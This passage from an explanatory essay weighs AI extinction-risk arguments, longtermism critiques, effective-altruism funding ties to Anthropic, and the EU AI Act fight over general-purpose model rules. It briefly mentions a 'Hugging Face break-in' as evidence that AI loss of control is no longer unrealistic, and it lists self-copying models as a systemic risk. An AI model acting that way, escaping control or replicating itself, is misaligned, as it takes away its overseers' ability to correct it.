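They also think extinction is a convenient worry for companies, because either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or humanity dies out and profits no longer matter. They overlook that a company that has to stop training new models to reduce the risk loses money long before anyone dies, and investors know this. Forlini reports that the Trump administration opposes a slowdown partly because it could sink the stock market.

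### Counting only people alive today

Most of these objections concern future generations, but the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on people who aren't born yet. A 10 percent risk of extinction, which is below Hubinger's estimate, amounts to 800 million expected deaths among people now alive.

It doesn't follow that AI safety should get more money than mosquito nets, because that depends on what the money achieves. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion would prevent one in a hundred AI catastrophes. If we keep that guess and suppose that the catastrophe would kill everyone, the cost of saving a living person depends on how likely the catastrophe is:

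| Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 percent | 8 million | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 1 percent | 80 million | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 10 percent | 800 million | 8 million | $125 |

Mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, are more cost-effective than AI safety spending if the risk of extinction from AI is 0.1 percent, but less cost-effective if the risk is above roughly 0.3 percent. If AI safety spending is a hundred times less effective than Greaves and MacAskill assumed, nets are more cost-effective even at a risk of 10 percent.

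The choice here depends on facts about AI and safety research, not on any view about the far future. Brennan says much the same about Torres's dispute with longtermists, arguing that whether people worry more about AI or the climate depends on whether they think AI might wipe out humanity within 30 years. Brennan adds that hardly anyone has rearranged their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. People who work on AI risk generally expect very powerful AI soon.

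### Accelerationists against safety advocates

Nosthoff and Maschewski count Musk, Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen among the prominent supporters of both longtermism and the Dark Enlightenment. Brennan objects that TESCREAL, a label Torres and Gebru invented for a similar grouping, hides a conflict among the people it covers. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen is an accelerationist who expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history and thinks people who delay it have the blood of the sick and starving on their hands.

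Brennan concedes that the two men share assumptions most outsiders would find strange, such as the idea that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would similarly notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about elections and free speech. The label helps point out such common ground, but it is useless for predicting whether somebody wants more AI or less.

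Loi and colleagues note that Thiel, by contrast, thinks technology is stagnating, and that the apocalypse he warns of is a world government that would hold back innovation. Binding international limits on AI, which many safety advocates want, would be a step towards such a government.

In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as "a hoax", Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of "sanctimonious rhetoric". In *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) describe a memo circulating in the White House in which a Trump adviser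 complains that the movement puts "future hypothetical people over the living".

That last line resembles Torres's criticism. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, also sounds like the German critics when he describes "overlapping institutions and fortunes" that are fighting over who controls the future. Shyam Sankar is a senior executive at Palantir, the data company that Thiel co-founded. Some of the people accused of spreading an ideology now make the same accusation, and they have an obvious interest in doing so because it helps them resist regulation. Their interest doesn't make the German critics wrong, just as Anthropic's interests don't make its warnings false.

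Trump's officials and the longtermists are now opponents on AI risk. This counts against two claims from 2025, that longtermism belongs to Trump's agenda and, from Loi and colleagues, that these schools of thought align well with his administration's politics. Critics can still point to Trump's promise to plant the American flag on Mars.

### How American is it?

The money behind longtermism is largely American. *Philosophy against the present*, an essay published by the University of Arts and Design in Karlsruhe, points out that technology figures such as Musk generously funded longtermist institutes in Oxford and Cambridge. Some of the ideas also have an American background. In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, Crary (2026) writes that Bostrom, as a graduate student, joined the email list of the Extropians, who hoped to overcome ageing and the limits of the human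 body through technology. She writes that when he coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, he meant threats to humanity's potential to become posthuman.

Bostrom is Swedish and worked in Oxford, where MacAskill and Ord also developed effective altruism. Tallinn, one of the best-known donors, is Estonian. In the earlier book *Transhumanistische Mythologie*, Schnetker places transhumanism mainly around California's technology companies but adds that it has followers all over the world. The concern is also not limited to an elite. In a *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity.

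A German argument for putting humanity's survival first predates longtermism. In *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), published in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology had made human action so powerful that ethics needed a new first duty, to ensure that human beings exist in the future. He thought nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, however great the possible gain. When a technology's effects are uncertain, he wanted decision-makers to give the bad forecast more weight than the good one.

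Jonas's argument doesn't use expected values or add up future happiness, so the objections about false precision and utilitarian bias don't apply to him. He wrote the book against technological utopias, and he would probably have disliked Bostrom's vision of 10^23 people living among the stars as much as Torres does. Still, anyone who accepts Jonas's rule has a reason to worry about AI extinction as soon as the danger is credible. Jonas was born in Mönchengladbach, fled the Nazis, and wrote the book in German after two decades of teaching in New York.

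The criticism is partly American as well. Nosthoff and Maschewski rely on Torres and Gebru, Crary and the historian Jill Lepore. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), in the American magazine Current Affairs, raised the possibility that Tallinn, with an estimated $900 million, played down climate change because it would not hurt him much. Stöcker later raised a similar suspicion in *Der Spiegel* by asking what longtermism's rich backers get out of it.

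### Effective altruism and Anthropic

Critics have their strongest case with Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, its president, told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term effective altruism, and the early employee Amanda Askell said it was "not a theme of the organization". *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers these remarks by pointing out that Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of the movement's most prominent funders and joined Anthropic in January 2025, and that Askell used to be married to MacAskill. Scribner adds that *Time* found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Dario Amodei also says he is not a member of the movement. People can sincerely reject a label, but the company is plainly close to the movement.

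The movement may soon have much more money. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism*, another attack on the movement, reports that six grantmakers aligned with it gave out $1.25 billion in 2025, and that Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth. Torres expects Anthropic's stock market listing to bring the movement many billions. This money should be safer than Bankman-Fried's was. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Anthropic has a real product and revenue, and that nobody could claw back donations from shares employees earned legitimately.

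Some effective altruists themselves see a danger in this. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, also on the forum, argues that safety groups that depend on Anthropic wealth will find it harder to say that Anthropic should be constrained. Even if nobody acts in bad faith, groups whose research is useful to the company are likely to get funding, and groups such as PauseAI, which want it to stop, are not.

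This is a serious conflict of interest. Donations from Anthropic's staff would give safety groups a reason to go easy on the company and to prefer remedies it can accept, whereas most German critics suspect that money leads people to exaggerate the danger. The incentive to go easy on the company is why some of the sharpest criticism of these ties comes from people who want AI stopped. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants "humanists" to take over the lead.

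## What does AlgorithmWatch want the AI Act to prioritise, and do extinction warnings get in the way?

AlgorithmWatch wants the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to deal first with the harm AI already does and to hold the developers of large models responsible for it. In 2023 it argued that extinction warnings distracted from this. The negotiations over the Act offer little support for that claim. In the fiercest dispute, groups that fear extinction asked for much the same rules as digital-rights groups, while governments and companies worried about competition opposed those rules.

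### AlgorithmWatch's answer to the pause letter

AlgorithmWatch is a Berlin non-profit, with a sister organisation in Zurich, that investigates how automated systems affect people. In April 2023 it responded to the pause letter with a statement on general-purpose AI (GPAI). The Act uses this term for models, such as large language models, that can perform many tasks.

AlgorithmWatch called ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney a huge step forward, and warned that anyone who plays them down also plays down their risks. It said such models can discriminate against people and violate their privacy. It also said that companies exploit people in the global south to train them, and that their energy use worsens the climate crisis. The models produce fake news and misleading images quickly and very cheaply, which can poison public debate. And because only a few companies can afford to build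 them, they encourage monopolies.

Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch's founder and director, said that "horror scenarios" were designed to distract from these dangers. He counted AI systems getting out of control among the "extremely unrealistic risks".

The judgement that a loss of control is extremely unrealistic is no longer tenable since the Hugging Face break-in, although that incident was a long way from extinction. AlgorithmWatch had changed its tone by 2025, when it took long-term risks seriously in a position paper.

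Angela Müller, AlgorithmWatch's head of policy, gave reasons for rejecting the pause that don't depend on how likely extinction is. She argued that Microsoft, Google and Meta had already invested billions and that six months without new models wouldn't undo the damage already under way. She also argued that a pause would strengthen the power of a few unelected people to define "ethical" AI, and would serve their profits. She is right that a pause alone would have done nothing about existing models. But lawmakers could have had both a pause and a law, and the letter also called for auditing and for liability when AI causes harm. Her point about profits is weaker, because a pause might have suited companies that wanted time to catch up with OpenAI but would have cost OpenAI money.

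### Duties for developers

AlgorithmWatch mainly wanted the law to cover the companies that develop a model as well as those that use it. Suppose a job centre builds a program for sorting applicants on top of a model from OpenAI. If the training data has made the model biased, the job centre can't fix that at the source, because it controls neither the data nor the model's design. A law that covered only the finished program would hold the job centre responsible for a fault that OpenAI is in the best position to fix. AlgorithmWatch therefore wanted duties to apply from the development stage onwards, and wanted to stop developers from using a standard disclaimer to pass all responsibility to their customers.

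It also asked for a broad definition of GPAI that covers more than chatbots and warned lawmakers against prescribing narrow tests that companies could treat as a checklist. Because researchers still disagree about how to evaluate these models, it recommended giving civil society and independent scientists a say.

AlgorithmWatch took these demands from a policy brief by a mainly US-based group. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute led the brief with Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of DAIR. Gebru is also one of the two inventors of the TESCREAL label. American origins are no reason to reject either the demands or the extinction warnings.

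### What the Act requires

The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by what people use them for and exempted developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models from several requirements. The member states and the European Parliament added a chapter on these models during the negotiations (European Parliamentary Research Service, *AI Act*, 2025). The EU published the final law in July 2024.

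The AI Act bans some practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the indiscriminate collection of pictures from the internet for facial recognition among them. Other uses, such as software that sorts CVs, marks exams or decides who gets credit, count as high-risk, and companies may offer them only under strict conditions. The bans and the high-risk rules deal directly with discrimination and privacy, the first harms on AlgorithmWatch's list.

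Developers of GPAI models have separate duties. They must document how their models work, give the companies that build on them the information they need, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attacks. Article 51 presumes such a risk if the training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (10 trillion trillion calculations).

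The Act's introductory recitals count discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy among the systemic risks, along with help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves, and the strictest duties are supposed to cover all of them. But the threshold for those duties measures size rather than harm, and a small model can discriminate as badly as a large one. A critic could therefore complain that the strictest duties apply where people who fear extinction would want them.

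AlgorithmWatch got much of what it had asked for. Developers now have legal duties that they can't disclaim. But it's still hard for someone harmed by an AI system to get compensation, because the Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive in 2025. Companies can also meet the rules for general-purpose AI by following a Code of Practice, and civil-society groups have long complained that industry had too much influence on it.

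### Germany, France and Italy resist

These duties almost disappeared in November 2023. The Parliament and Spain, which negotiated for the member states, wanted basic rules for all GPAI models (then usually called foundation models) and stricter rules for the most powerful. On 9 November, opponents in a working group of the member states rejected any rules for these models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes a sudden reversal by Germany, France and Italy under pressure from their own AI companies, above all Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France. The Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

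In a short paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the three governments argued that the risks lie in how people use AI rather than in the technology itself, which is the opposite of AlgorithmWatch's view. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Developers would have to publish a model card, a fact sheet with details such as the number of parameters, the intended use and the results of tests for bias. The governments would consider penalties only after an observation period, and only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct this. They also rejected stricter rules for the most powerful models.

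Digital-rights groups strongly opposed the proposal. Amnesty International (2023) urged the three governments not to give in to the tech industry, and Open Future objected to letting AI companies regulate themselves. Jascha Bareis wrote in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the proposal would shift costs and liability from the biggest AI companies to the thousands of businesses and public agencies that use their models.

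The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, took the same side. In July 2023 its staff members Brakel and Uuk (2023) had argued in *FLI Position Paper* that the safety warnings underlined the need for a strong AI Act, and they mentioned "ongoing and growing harms" as a reason for passing it. In November the institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* made an argument similar to AlgorithmWatch's. It warned that a model trained on biased data will discriminate more, whatever the companies using it do. It added that firms can ignore voluntary codes, as X had shown by leaving the EU's code on disinformation, and that many developers already published model cards. Unlike AlgorithmWatch, it also mentioned weapons and dangerous pathogens.

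Control AI, a campaign group that warns of extinction, published a YouGov poll in the same month. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) reports that more than 80 percent of the 1,000 respondents in Germany, France, Italy and Spain wanted the makers of AI models to be liable for damage, so that they couldn't shift the blame to smaller firms. AlgorithmWatch had demanded this in April. Researchers, think tanks and civil-society groups also wrote a joint letter supporting Spain's approach, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* (2023).

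The deal that negotiators reached on 8 December included binding rules for all GPAI models and the stricter tier that the three governments had opposed.

### The fight over delay

Since then AlgorithmWatch has mostly had to defend the law. By summer 2025 industry and several governments wanted to "stop the clock" on parts that did not yet apply. On 9 July, 52 organisations and experts protested in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They pointed out that companies wanted a delay because technical standards weren't ready, although industry was mainly responsible for holding up the standards. Besides AlgorithmWatch, the German signatories included Digitalcourage and Digitale Gesellschaft, which campaign for privacy and civil rights online. The Future Society, a think tank that also works on large-scale risks from advanced AI, signed too.

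In November 2025 the Commission proposed the changes anyway, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The three German groups protested again the following spring, in Amnesty International's *Open Letter*. They and 37 other signatories criticised the Commission for not producing an impact assessment, and feared that the changes would weaken protection against high-risk systems. For example, authorities that protect fundamental rights would find it harder to get documents directly from the companies and public bodies that use these systems.

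They lost on the main point. The member states gave their final approval on 29 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026), and the changes took effect in late July. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and migration were due to apply from August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices will start in August 2028. The rules for GPAI models, which already applied, remained in force. Lawmakers also banned AI systems that create images of child abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent, and that ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

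Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus from the opposite position. She thinks the Act regulates too much, and that Brussels has gained time without fixing this.

The delay affects the part of the law that matters most for present harms, while the rules for the largest models remain. That looks like what AlgorithmWatch had feared, but the official reasons were different. The Council of the EU's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, refers to competitiveness and less bureaucracy and doesn't mention extinction. The regulation itself cites the missing standards.

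### Did extinction talk weaken the law?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, thinks extinction warnings did get in the way. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published on 17 April 2026, he compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in 1953. The tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by demanding more research. AI executives, he argues, draw attention to a future catastrophe instead, which makes present harm look small and lets them claim that only they can control their creations. He admits that they probably never agreed on this in a secret meeting, and thinks they noticed how well the story worked.

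His main political example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. He writes that she repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction in September 2023, praised the voluntary rules of American AI companies seconds later, and "a few months later" pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

The first part is true. Von der Leyen quoted the statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament and then welcomed the American companies' commitments. But Kayser-Bril attributes the statement only to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although leading scientists had also signed it. He also leaves out that, in the same speech, von der Leyen called the AI Act a model for the whole world and pressed for its adoption as soon as possible. She wanted companies to follow its principles voluntarily until it took effect, not as a substitute for the law.

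The last part doesn't fit the dates, because the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. Kayser-Bril may have meant November 2023, when the Commission suggested a compromise with softer rules for foundation models. But the Commission was trying to settle a dispute that Germany, France and Italy had started, and its compromise kept the stricter tier. The resulting law was tougher on GPAI developers than the Commission's 2021 draft.

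The three governments also did not use the argument that Kayser-Bril describes, and their paper contains nothing about extinction. They wanted European companies to keep up in a "global race", and Bareis lists fear of foreign competition among the main stories that big technology companies tell politicians. He also accuses these companies of exploiting the excitement over ChatGPT with an alarmist story about social upheaval, which is closer to Kayser-Bril's theory. But a company that wants weak rules for its models gains little by telling lawmakers that those models could kill everyone.

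Kayser-Bril has a better point about the change in political language. He found no mention of societal collapse among the AI risks in documents from the US government in 2016 and the Commission in 2021, but by 2023 the Commission's president was talking about extinction. The warnings may well have helped to get the rules on systemic risk into the Act. But if they had crowded out other concerns, the rest of the law would probably have shrunk. Instead, the number of banned practices rose from four in the Commission's 2021 draft to eight in the final version. This is a crude measure, because some of the bans have wide exceptions for the police, but it doesn't suggest that lawmakers forgot about present harm.

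### What headlines do to readers

The distraction claim is also about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments testing whether people worry less about present harms after reading about extinction. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran the experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain.

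One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about present problems such as biased decisions and misinformation, a third read about the benefits of AI, and a control group saw no headlines. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items like *New York Times* stories. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

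The extinction headlines worked, in that readers became more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the first experiment the rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Their views of present harms changed as follows, compared with the control group:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
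| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Just missed |
| How much they would matter (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

Only one result clearly suggests that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter somewhat less. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, which had more participants. People in that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

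This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people indifferent to discrimination or fake news. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of such coverage, and it isn't direct evidence about Germany. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly because worrying about one didn't stop them worrying about the other, but parliamentary committees have limited time and foundations have limited money. AlgorithmWatch's complaint was mainly about politics, and these experiments can't show whether extinction warnings change what lawmakers discuss, whom lobbyists get to meet or which research gets funding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes a similar distinction between individual readers and institutions.

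Extinction warnings may not be a very effective way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They think campaigns built around extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. Their study came out before the alarm of September 2026, but if they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.
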